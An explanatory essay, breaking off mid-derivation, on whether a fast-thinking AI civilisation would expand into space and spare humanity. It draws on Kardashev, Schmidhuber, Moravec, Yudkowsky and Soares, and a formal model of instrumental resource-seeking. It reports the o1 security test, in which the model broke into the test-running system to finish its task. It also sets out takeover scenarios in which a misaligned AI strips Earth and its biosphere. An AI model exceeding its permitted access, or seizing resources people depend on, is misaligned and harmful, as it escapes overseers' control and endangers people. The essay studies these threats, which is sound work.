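# Would a fast-thinking AI civilisation expand into space and leave human societies alone?

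## The question, the Kardashev scale and the speed of thought

Some people who write about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously the idea of a civilisation of AI minds, a very large population that thinks thousands or millions of times faster than people and runs its own mines, factories and power plants. People tend to confuse the question of whether such a civilisation would have reason to spread into space quickly with the question of what it would do about slow societies, such as humanity, whose members think and decide at human speed.

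Whether an AI civilisation expands into space and whether it leaves humans alone are separate questions. It might settle every star within reach and leave Earth as a kind of park, or it might never launch a ship and still crowd people off the planet. "Leaving people alone" is also too vague to be much use, because a fast civilisation could treat a slow society in at least four ways.

The fast civilisation might ignore the slow society and have no policy towards it at all. People would then be safe as long as they had nothing the AI minds wanted and weren't in the way of anything the AIs were building. Or it might deliberately spare the slow society, giving up sunlight, ore or a planet's worth of building material so that people can carry on. It might absorb the society by merging with its members or turning them into emulations. An emulation, or "em", is a working copy of a particular human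 brain that runs on a computer, at any speed the hardware allows. Or it might displace people by taking the land, energy or sunlight they live on. Displacement doesn't require hatred. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could displace people as a side effect of building something else. An AI that does exactly what its makers wanted could also displace people, if its makers wanted the land.

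A civilisation that ignores people while it is small may displace them once it has grown, even if its views and goals stay the same.

### Speed-up and subjective time

A mind's speed-up is how many times faster than a human it thinks. Its subjective time is time measured by how much thinking it does, and equals clock time multiplied by the speed-up.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which a friend drops a teacup while you watch at 10,000 times human speed. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from an ordinary table, so for the fast mind the fall lasts 4,000 seconds, a bit over an hour. Bostrom writes "several hours", which would require a drop from an upstairs window. The other figures in the passage are more accurate. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-year doctorate takes about three and a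 half hours, so Bostrom is right that a fast mind could write a thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour working day contains about 900 years of thought.

Faster thinking does not speed up communication or physical processes. Sandberg (2018) points out that computing power still seems far from any fundamental limit, but that communication has already reached one, and that the inertia of large moving parts slows anything that has to move matter. Steel would still cool at the same rate, so at a million-fold speed-up a six-hour furnace run would last nearly 700 subjective years. Even signal delays across one planet would become long waits.

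Fast minds would not have to be impatient, because they could choose how long a wait feels. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) observe in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that minds running as software could lower their clock speed or pause altogether, and a voyage of a thousand years might then feel like an instant. Waiting would still have a downside if they lost anything else of value in the meantime.

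Faster thinking also requires more power. If a computer uses a fixed amount of energy per step, a mind sped up a million-fold needs a million times the power it would at human speed. The same power supply could therefore run a million minds at human speed or one mind a million times faster.

### Terms for expansion

That makes energy an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with almost any other aim. Matter and security are others. Sandberg and colleagues base much of their argument on this idea. They reason that a civilisation can nearly always do better with more resources, whether it cares about happiness, knowledge or something stranger.

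The largest energy supply for a civilisation near a star is the star itself, and the usual proposal for tapping it is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the star and catch much of its light. Expanding beyond that star calls for self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination, so the senders need to build only the first few. Sandberg and colleagues report from earlier work that the resources of one solar system would be enough to send colonising devices to practically every other system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. Because space is expanding, a probe launched now could only ever arrive at a limited set of galaxies, known as the reachable universe. An earlier launch can reach a larger volume, which is one reason timing matters.

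Whether a civilisation can choose its own timing depends on who is in charge. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including its territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton, and any of them could contain many agents with goals of their own. A government of Earth is no longer a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach, so a singleton that wants to remain one has a reason to be careful about whom it sends out. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He lists as one advantage that it could prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors use up the resources they are competing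 for.

### Kardashev's types and Sagan's formula

The Kardashev scale, the usual yardstick for civilisations of this size, ranks them by the power they use: roughly a planet's worth (Type I), a star's (Type II) or a galaxy's (Type III). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the types in 1964, in a paper on how much power an alien civilisation could put into a radio transmitter.

| Type | Kardashev's figure (1964) | What it stood for | The same figure on Sagan's scale | Sagan's threshold |
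|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | about 4×10¹² W | human power use in 1964 | 0.66 | 10¹⁶ W |
| II | about 4×10²⁶ W | the output of the Sun | 2.06 | 10²⁶ W |
| III | about 4×10³⁷ W | the output of 10¹¹ Suns | 3.16 | 10³⁶ W |

Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory quoted in Space.com's *The Kardashev scale*, thinks Kardashev picked comparisons that are easy to visualise, and is "almost tempted to say it's a publicity stunt". Those comparisons have invited loose reading. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) complains that writers who parse other formulas about alien life with great care treat Kardashev's types impressionistically. This is clearest with Type I, which for Kardashev was roughly humanity's level at the time. Writers later took it to mean all the power a planet receives from its star, and Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale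 for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, dates the earliest known use of this definition to 1994.

In between came the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1973 found the gaps between the types too wide for serious use and suggested decimal steps: Type 1.0 for 10¹⁶ watts, 1.1 for 10¹⁷ watts, and so on. Later writers turned this into a formula, with P as the power in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

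Each whole type is then ten billion times the one below.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6×10²⁰ joules, up 1.7% on the year before. A year has about 3.16×10⁷ seconds, so average power was about 1.9×10¹³ watts. Subtracting 6 from the base-10 logarithm of that figure, 13.28, and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73.

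Whether humanity counts as Type I depends on the definition. Humanity now uses nearly five times Kardashev's figure but only about one five-hundredth of Sagan's. If Type I means using all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, gives as 1.74×10¹⁷ watts, the threshold is seventeen times Sagan's, at K = 1.12. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, projects that humanity will reach Type I around 2500 if growth continues at the rate since 1975. At the 2025 rate of 1.7% a year, humanity would reach Sagan's threshold about a century sooner.

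For a fast civilisation, the more useful number is the doubling time, the clock time an economy takes to double its output or power use. Growth of 1.7% a year means a doubling time of about 41 years. Going from today's power use to the Sun's whole output takes 44 doublings, or about 1,800 years at that rate. An AI economy that doubled every year would need 44 years, if nothing slowed it.

### What the scale leaves out

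The Kardashev scale measures civilisations in watts, a sensible unit for radio transmitters but a poorer guide to what a population of minds on computers would want. One reason is that the scale counts every watt alike, whether it heats a house or runs a mind. Gurses estimates that data centres accounted for only 0.7% of humanity's energy supply in 2025.

The Kardashev scale also ignores how much computation a civilisation gets from each joule. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, known as Landauer's limit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat. At room temperature that is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, it is 110 times less. Two civilisations with the same K could therefore differ a hundredfold in how much they think if one runs its computers somewhere much colder. On these grounds,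 Ćirković and Bradbury wrote in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that astronomers should "either entirely abandon or significantly modify" Kardashev's classification.

Real computers use far more energy per irreversible operation than the physical minimum. Gurses adds a second index to Kardashev's, for energy per operation. Raising humanity's power use to Sagan's Type I would multiply the computation it could do by about 500. Perfecting its chips, with no extra power, could multiply it by about 500,000, and releasing the heat somewhere colder could multiply it by another hundred or so. A fast civilisation could thus grow enormously in subjective terms before it needed much of its first star's energy, let alone a second star. This would delay its need for more energy but not remove it. Gurses notes that once irreversible operations use as little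 energy as physics permits, the remaining ways to do more of them are more power and better places to release the waste heat. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, can use less energy than this minimum for much of the work, but correcting errors still requires some erasure.

The Kardashev scale measures power in watts, so it also leaves out a civilisation's demand for matter. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, argue that Kardashev's types are best understood as a "luminosity limit", the most that a civilisation could collect from starlight in a given region. But over ten billion years the Sun radiates less than a thousandth of the energy locked up in its mass. Gurses lists 0.7% as the share released by fusing hydrogen into helium, and up to 32% for matter falling into a fast-spinning black hole. A civilisation that could use such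 methods might prefer a star's mass to its light. It would also want matter for other purposes, such as memory. At one bit per atom, the Earth would hold about 10⁵⁰ bits. This demand is important to anyone who lives on a planet, because the planet could be used as raw material.

A civilisation may also prefer to save energy for later. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature and the universe is cooling, so a joule could power more computation in the future than it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that waiting could multiply the total computation by as much as 10³⁰, because the background radiation that fills space will cool from 2.7 kelvin to a floor of about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ kelvin in some 1.4 trillion years. They call this waiting aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as a reason why astronomers see no aliens.

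Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the calculation rests on a hidden assumption that all the disorder from computing has to go straight into the background radiation. Erasing errors uses up order, and one bit of order clears one bit of error at any temperature. A civilisation can put this disorder into the cooler parts of matter it already controls, and it loses nothing by doing so today. It gains from waiting only after it has taken all the matter it can get and used up all the order in it. The thermodynamics of the reply looks sound, although Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out much of real cosmology.

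The two sides differ less on expansion than they seem to. The sleepers that Sandberg and colleagues describe gather their raw material before they sleep. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling universe gives a civilisation an additional incentive to take control of as much of it as possible, even the inert parts. On Sandberg and colleagues' account, a civilisation could hold a whole cluster of galaxies while using almost no power, which would rank it below present-day humanity on Kardashev's scale.

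Kardashev assumed that power use would keep growing at 1% a year. Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that later users of the scale also assumed that a civilisation which uses more energy takes up more space. Energy use and expansion do not always go together in the ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now that Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed in an earlier paper. In one of them, humanity's domain stretches from Venus to Neptune, but it uses only about a third more energy than today. Five of the ten have stopped growing, four are still growing, only one of them at close to Kardashev's 1%, and the last swings between growth and collapse. All ten keep recognisable humans and a living biosphere, so they are weak evidence about a civilisation of machines, but they show that spreading out and using more power are separate choices.

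If an AI civilisation instead stayed on Earth and kept growing, it could do great harm to its human neighbours, because all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that energy growth of 1% a year would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years. That is about 14 doublings, so an economy on Earth whose energy use doubled every year would reach the same point in about 14 years.

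Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, nevertheless defends the scale. In a review marking its fiftieth anniversary, he treats it as a rule of thumb for people who look for aliens, for whom a crude, single-number measure is useful. Telescopes have a chance of detecting heavy power use, and searches for Type II and Type III civilisations have relied on that. The types also match the way matter clumps into planets, stars and galaxies. Rival schemes tend to end up resembling Kardashev's. Galántai, a critic of the scale, would rank civilisations by the size of the disaster they could survive, but those that could survive bigger disasters turn out to be those that have spread over more space.

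Ćirković lists cases in which the scale would fail. In the Introdus case, which borrows from a Greg Egan novel, a whole society uploads itself into tiny, very efficient computers and stops dealing with the outside world. Ćirković considers such exceptions too rare and bizarre to matter much in practice. That may be reasonable for astronomers planning a search, but it is harder to accept here, because a civilisation of fast AI minds looks much more like Introdus than like the radio engineers Kardashev had in mind. Ćirković took that possibility more seriously in an earlier paper with Bradbury. They suggested that minds no longer shaped by biology might lose the urge to fill every available niche and care more about computing efficiently, which would draw them towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. The scale is therefore a decent measure of how much power is at stake, but a bad guide to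 how a civilisation would want to use it.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on the question. Some people expect that AI minds would find space a better home than Earth and, after moving there, lose interest in humans. Others think the expansion would include Earth, since its matter and sunlight are useful. A more hopeful group accepts that AI would expand everywhere it could, but thinks sparing humanity would use so few of its resources that even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. Others doubt that fast minds would go far, because signal delays would give them a strong reason to stay close together.

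## The view that AI would move to space and lose interest in humans

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for decades that AI minds will leave for space and mostly stop thinking about people. He says he has held this view since he was a teenager in the 1970s, when his mother told him he was crazy. With his student Sepp Hochreiter, he developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google, Apple and Facebook later used for speech recognition and translation.

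Schmidhuber gives the fullest version in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, which begins with where the resources are. Our "thin film of biosphere", he writes, receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This is correct, since Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion. Space is also "hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately designed robots". He therefore expects curious AIs that set their own goals to build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and spread outwards. Machines would have to make the slow first trip to each star and build a receiver. After that, AIs could travel there by radio at the speed of light.

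Schmidhuber expects a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, some competing and some working together, rather than a singleton. People could try to join them by uploading their minds, but he thinks the uploads would have to change beyond recognition to keep up.

He told The Hindu, in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that AIs will at first find humans fascinating because they'll want to understand life and their own origins. Later, he said, they will care more about each other and will "emigrate" to where the sunlight is. In an interview for BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He adds that people are smarter than ants but haven't set out to kill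 them all, and that ants still far outnumber us.

He is less sure that the interest will fade than this suggests. In a later talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he bet that the AI scientists of the future would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. But good records might satisfy that curiosity, so it doesn't do much to protect living people.

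### The forecasts

Schmidhuber told a conference in 2016 that there would be "trillions of self-replicating robot factories" in the asteroid belt in 2050, and that AI would colonise the galaxy "a few million years later", according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The headline misstates his prediction by dating the colonisation of the galaxy to the 2050s.

His estimate of how long AI would take to spread across the galaxy has varied. At a United Nations summit in June 2017, covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said it would happen within a few hundred thousand years, starting this century. That December, Axios (2017) quoted him as saying "a couple of million years" and reported his prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2050. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it in 300,000 years means averaging a third of the speed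 of light, while two million years requires only 5%. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, an interview by 田 (2024) for the Chinese outlet Jazzyear, he said AI would take over the whole visible universe within a few tens of billions of years. This can't be right as stated, because most visible galaxies lie outside the reachable universe.

The 2050 forecast would require 40 doublings to get from one factory to a trillion. The number of factories would have to double about every seven months if the first were running today, or every three months if the first opens in 2040. *Applied Astrobiology*, a 2025 review of the future of life in space, says that partly or fully self-replicating robots "remain far from practical implementation".

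Schmidhuber openly acknowledges the obstacles. He told Jazzyear that no 3D printer can make a complete copy of itself, since it depends on mines, refineries, other machines and many people to fix things. According to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), he said in May 2026 that AI dominates the digital world but has not yet conquered the physical one. He does expect "enormous commercial pressure" to build self-copying industry, because whoever owns it will become very rich. That is a good reason to think companies will try, but it is little help in predicting when they'll succeed. Trillions of factories by 2050 looks too early to plan around, although the rest of his argument would still hold if they arrived a century later.

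### Moravec's earlier and darker version

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines a middle of the 21st century in which fully automated companies do all the essential work and humans tax them to fund a sort of universal pension. Industry then moves off the planet because voters put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth, and competition forces companies into research projects too big and risky to run there. A company can avoid both problems by sending a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it grows using local material and energy.

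Some people would move to space too. Moravec proposes that anyone who wants to become a powerful machine should have to give up their legal status as a human, including the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space.

Schmidhuber and Moravec give different reasons for machines to leave Earth. Schmidhuber's AIs go because space has more to offer, while Moravec's companies go largely because taxes make Earth an expensive place to do business, which requires humans to still be in charge of the taxes. Moravec also doesn't rely on the machines losing interest in humans. He wants company law built into their minds, with "police" clauses that make law-abiding companies act together against outlaws. He suggests extending those clauses to cover planetary defence, since activities elsewhere in the solar system could threaten Earth.

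Moravec worried about machines that nobody supervises. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's database of old predictions, he asks the reader to suppose that a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running in space. The result, he says, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would compete, evolve quickly, turn all the local materials into more machines and use all the available solar energy. The local materials are those in space, and Moravec doesn't describe the machines coming back to strip the Earth. But if he meant "all available solar energy" literally, it would include sunlight heading for Earth.

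Moravec thought the competition would be fairly peaceful, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the remains. He also expected a reputation for decency to be an advantage among beings that live for a very long time and remember everyone they deal with. But he wrote in the 1994 essay that an entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and he thought this might be routine for people who wait too long on "slow Earth" before they convert themselves and join in.

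### Does using space replace using Earth?

Schmidhuber has never laid his argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI minds will be able to run and copy their own industry in space without human help.
2. Nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system is somewhere other than Earth.
3. Machines can work at least as well in space as they can on Earth.
4. AI minds will care mostly about other AI minds and will have no particular wish to harm people.
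5. **Using space will replace using Earth instead of adding to it.** (The conclusion rests on this premise.)

Therefore AI minds will move away and leave people alone.

If the first four premises are true, the machines would expand into space, but they wouldn't necessarily leave Earth, since an AI could use both. Schmidhuber says a lot in support of those four premises and very little in support of premise 5.

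Schmidhuber's own examples count against this view. He told The Hindu that you should be afraid of others when you share goals with them and have to fight over those goals. People and AIs would both want energy and matter, whatever else they wanted, so by this test people are safe only if the AIs get theirs elsewhere. His frog example also gives the view little support. When humans spread across the world, they didn't abandon the places they already lived in, and they drained many ponds without any hostility towards frogs. He concedes in the same interview that humans have accidentally wiped out many species.

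Schmidhuber expects AIs to compete with one another, which makes premise 5 harder to believe. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that attempts to ensure that every AI is provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects many users to give their AIs goals that partly conflict with human ones, and he thinks the laws of physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals win. In that competition, an AI that uses both the asteroids and the Earth has at least a small advantage over one that uses only the asteroids.

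Schmidhuber told Jazzyear that "almost all AIs" will soon be far from Earth, but those that stay could still be more than enough to crowd people out. If there were a trillion AIs and only one in a million stayed, Earth would still have a million of them.

Premise 5 could still be true if the AIs wanted little. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, describes a paper by Sergey Ivliev, who has a doctorate in mathematical economics. Ivliev argues that a rational AI would have no use for conquest or prestige and would expand only to avoid depending on a single location. It would send out small probes carrying its knowledge, and would limit their ability to copy themselves so that they didn't overrun the galaxy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 4.5×10¹³ joules, a little over two seconds of humanity's current energy supply.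 Such an AI might well have no reason to take the Earth. But the probes are backups for a civilisation that stays at home, so sending them wouldn't make its neighbours any safer, and their safety would depend on the AI's modest wants.

Premise 5 could also hold if AIs would lose more than they gained by taking Earth. Moravec proposes taxes and planetary defence for roughly this purpose. This protection would last only as long as people could enforce it.

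Even premise 3 may be false at the start. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues for self-replicating industry in space, but grants that Earth has many advantages that would make starting here easier and cheaper. It describes the main benefit of space as "real estate that biology does not need". That benefit gives people a good reason to want the factories off Earth, but an AI that didn't care about biology would not share it, and might build here first because it was cheaper. The years before the machines leave could then be the most dangerous for humans.

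### Making space the cheaper option

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a proposal that is more modest than Schmidhuber's prediction. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, explains why he isn't very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes a passage in which he suggests speeding up the development of outer space, so that humans and AIs compete less over scarce resources. He points out that space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people, and that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others are already trying to put data centres there.

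Smith's argument doesn't require every AI to leave. If energy and room in space become easy enough to get, AIs should at least be less keen to fight people for what's on Earth.

He combines this with the idea of letting a fairly smart AI rewrite its own utility function, the measure of how much it wants each outcome. It could then make itself perfectly content and turn into what Smith calls a "harmless stoner". Economists usually assume that having a little more of something always makes an agent better off. Smith argues that this assumption fails for an agent that can decide to be satisfied. He cites the shift in spending from goods to services in rich societies as evidence that wants can level off.

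The two ideas are stronger together. If an AI can have enough, space might supply it, which would make premise 5 true. If it always wants more, easily obtained resources in space may only change the order in which it takes things. It is also unclear why such an AI would choose to want less, since that would usually work against its current goals. Faster space development is also risky because machines would sooner have an industrial base that people can't supervise, which is how Moravec's wildlife begins.

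Others have argued that AI would prefer the Moon. The clearest statement of this view is *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible* (2023), a short, unpopular post on the forum LessWrong by a user called archeon. Archeon argues that Earth's water, weather and strong gravity make it harder to build on than the Moon, which has no weather, no life and much weaker gravity. One reader objected that the Moon's extreme temperature swings would be bad for silicon. Archeon agreed but thought the Moon's advantages outweighed this.

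The gravity argument holds for launches, since escaping the Moon takes about 22 times less energy per kilogram than escaping the Earth. Archeon also claims that mining, processing and manufacturing would take orders of magnitude less energy there, but that doesn't follow, because pulling the oxygen out of a metal ore takes the same energy anywhere. A preference for the Moon wouldn't necessarily help people either, as archeon thinks AI has no need for humans, "only our resources". Moravec suspected that the Moon might be off limits to any business that would change how it looks.

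### Orbital data centres

Companies have begun to make plans based on a modest version of premise 3. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. They would orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up and pass data to each other by laser. The FCC accepted the application for filing on February 4, which opened it to public comment but did not approve it.

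The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX as calling the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". It would be a very small step. Even if each satellite used a full megawatt, which is a generous assumption, a million of them would use 10¹² watts, about a twentieth of what humanity uses now. The Sun puts out nearly 400 trillion times as much power as the satellites would use. On Sagan's version of the scale, they would move humanity from 0.728 to 0.730.

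The main argument for putting AI data centres in orbit is sunlight. In its application, SpaceX says the satellites would have "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance costs" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*). That leaves out the cost of building and launching them. Cooling is also harder than the cold of space might suggest, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and a satellite has to radiate it all. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Files Federal Request To Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* raises this problem and reports a widespread belief that SpaceX asked for a million satellites as a starting point for negotiation and would end up with far fewer.

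According to a reader's comment under the IEEE ComSoc article, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, dismissed the plan as "far from reality" and uneconomic. His company rents out data centres on the ground and SpaceX sells rocket launches, so neither is a neutral judge. Perhaps more telling, SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt the system from the usual deployment deadlines and the bond that operators normally post.

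SpaceX's reason for wanting to go to orbit is important for premise 5. Converge Digest reports the company's argument that demand for AI computing is starting to outgrow what data centres on the ground can supply, because power, cooling and new grid connections are limited. This resembles Moravec's story, in which industry leaves because Earth has become a difficult place to expand. But SpaceX isn't proposing to shut anything down on the ground. It would launch satellites from Earth to add to the computing there, and according to Fortune (2026) it wants them to meet the "explosive growth of data demands driven by AI".

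## The view that AI would take Earth along with everything else

Schmidhuber's argument depends on AIs using space instead of Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a misaligned AI would use both. They expect it to spread through space as fast as it can and ruin the Earth in the process, though not out of dislike for anyone.

### The argument from instrumental goals

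The reasoning behind this view builds on work by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) summarise in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any highly capable AI would by default have "basic drives" to stay in working order, preserve its goals and gather resources, because failing at these would usually make it less able to achieve its goals. In 2012 Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

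Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Together, the two ideas make even silly goals dangerous. His example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the AI would always have a reason to acquire more matter and energy for computers. People need some of that matter and energy to live. The AI might cooperate with them while that produced more digits, but Bostrom expects it to destroy them as soon as doing so would produce more.

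The astronomer Michael Garrett reaches a similar conclusion in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He suggests that a superintelligence focused on efficient computation might see living things as a nuisance because they need so much energy and space.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

In 2024 Yudkowsky replied to people who want AI development to go faster and who say that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He worked out how much sunlight an AI would give up if it surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap for Earth. It is the same tiny share that Schmidhuber starts from, about one part in 2.2 billion, and it follows from the Earth's radius r (6.37×10⁶ metres) and its distance d from the Sun (1.5×10¹¹ metres):

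πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5×10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he put at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you just because he is rich.

Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could happily spend $77 on something he wanted. But Arnault's fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, and there are far more things than that to spend it on. Someone who needs one of those gifts has to hope that Arnault cares about them in particular.

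Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive with the resources of one planet, so the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

The reply succeeds against the argument it addresses, because the size of the solar system doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to leave anything for people. The timing of the AI's choice also matters. The sunlight reaching Earth is a tiny share of the Sun's output but about 9,000 times humanity's current power use, so it would be very valuable to an AI civilisation that had only just begun to build in space.

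Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that Earth would freeze over if an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson swarm. Earth might not freeze, because the swarm's collectors would eventually have to release the energy as heat, and a swarm inside Earth's orbit would send some of it toward Earth. But that heat would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use to grow.

Yudkowsky argues that the economic principle of comparative advantage does not show that an AI would trade with people for their sunlight rather than take it. The principle shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other country's land. Suppose Earth's sunlight would be worth 100 units to an AI in its own machines, while people using the same sunlight could make goods worth 1 unit to it. The AI would gain at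 most 1 unit from trade, and up to 100 from taking the sunlight, minus what it would lose in a fight. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. He says the remaining horses are around because some people like them.

### Could an AI have enough?

All this assumes that at least some AIs would want all of the Sun's energy and not just a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect this. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can solve hard problems, and he thinks training AIs on hard problems makes them tenacious.

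His evidence is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test software had kept the computer from starting. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the computer and had it print the text. This is good evidence of tenacity but weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, because the task had a clear end and the model was only trying to reach it.

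Yudkowsky and Soares return to the question in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Divers will fight for air if their equipment fails, but they don't spend their lives stockpiling oxygen. Most people's wish for wealth or a better world is harder to satisfy. Someone with both kinds of want can still use more resources after the first kind is satisfied. They conclude that an AI with thousands of wants would always have a use for more resources if even one of those wants had no limit.

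Even an AI with a modest goal could expand if it was never quite sure it had succeeded or wanted to protect its success forever. An AI that only wanted one particular car to be red could keep using resources to check the paint and build defences against anyone who might repaint it. People who hold this view offer this argument in reply to Smith, who hopes for a contented AI.

The supplement's chimpanzee example is a response to the idea that an AI civilisation would take space instead of Earth. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. People want land and wood from the forests where chimpanzees live. They already have plenty of land elsewhere, but they can keep it and take the forests as well. This is a better comparison than Schmidhuber's frogs because it shows how a powerful species can seriously harm a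 weaker one that it mostly wishes well. But chimpanzees have survived so far partly because some people protect them.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people would be safe even if the AI could be fully satisfied. It might see people as competitors, or as the likely makers of a rival AI. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems, it might start by extracting what it needed from Earth, because its industry would be there.

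Soares adds that burning the biosphere for fuel could help an AI launch its probes sooner and so reach more galaxies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the chemical energy in living things at around 10⁸ joules per square metre of land, about ten days' worth of sunlight on the same area. That comes to about 1.5×10²² joules over all of Earth's land. This would meet humanity's present energy use for 25 years, but the Sun puts out as much in 40 microseconds. An AI would therefore have far more reason to burn the biosphere at the start of an expansion than later.

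Schmidhuber hopes that curiosity would make AIs want to keep people around, at least for a while. Another page of the supplement, *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, replies that an AI with a taste for interesting things could probably make something more interesting out of the same matter.

### A model with two regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of when an agent would leave alone a place it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region and divides its resources among them. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and resources from one region can be used in another. The agent picks the plan with the highest final score, which is the sum of the scores for all the regions. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

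Their main idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that always gives back what the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later repay it. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without using anything from the region, and let V be a score it can get elsewhere with what the cheap lunch provides. Let c be the most that the state of the region itself could add to the agent's score. Every one of the agent's best plans then takes something from the region if:

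V > u + c

For an indifferent agent c is zero, so any gain at all is enough.

As an example under the rules of the toy "Bit Universe", suppose there are two regions, Space and Earth, with ten cells each. The agent gets a point for every Space cell that is switched on, and all the Space cells start switched off. Switching on a cell takes one unit of energy. The agent can get a unit by burning any cell in either region, which permanently ruins that cell.

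If the agent leaves Earth alone, it can at most burn five Space cells to switch on the other five, so u is 5. If it burns Earth's ten cells, it can switch on all ten Space cells, so V is 10, and an agent that doesn't care about Earth will therefore burn it.

If Space instead has a million cells and Earth still has ten, the agent can score 500,000 without Earth and 500,005 with it. Earth is then a tiny part of the universe, but the agent still burns it because doing so adds five points.

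If the agent cares about Earth, the result may change. Suppose Earth's cells start switched on and the agent gets w points for each one that stays on. Then c is 10w, and burning Earth pays only if w is less than 0.5:

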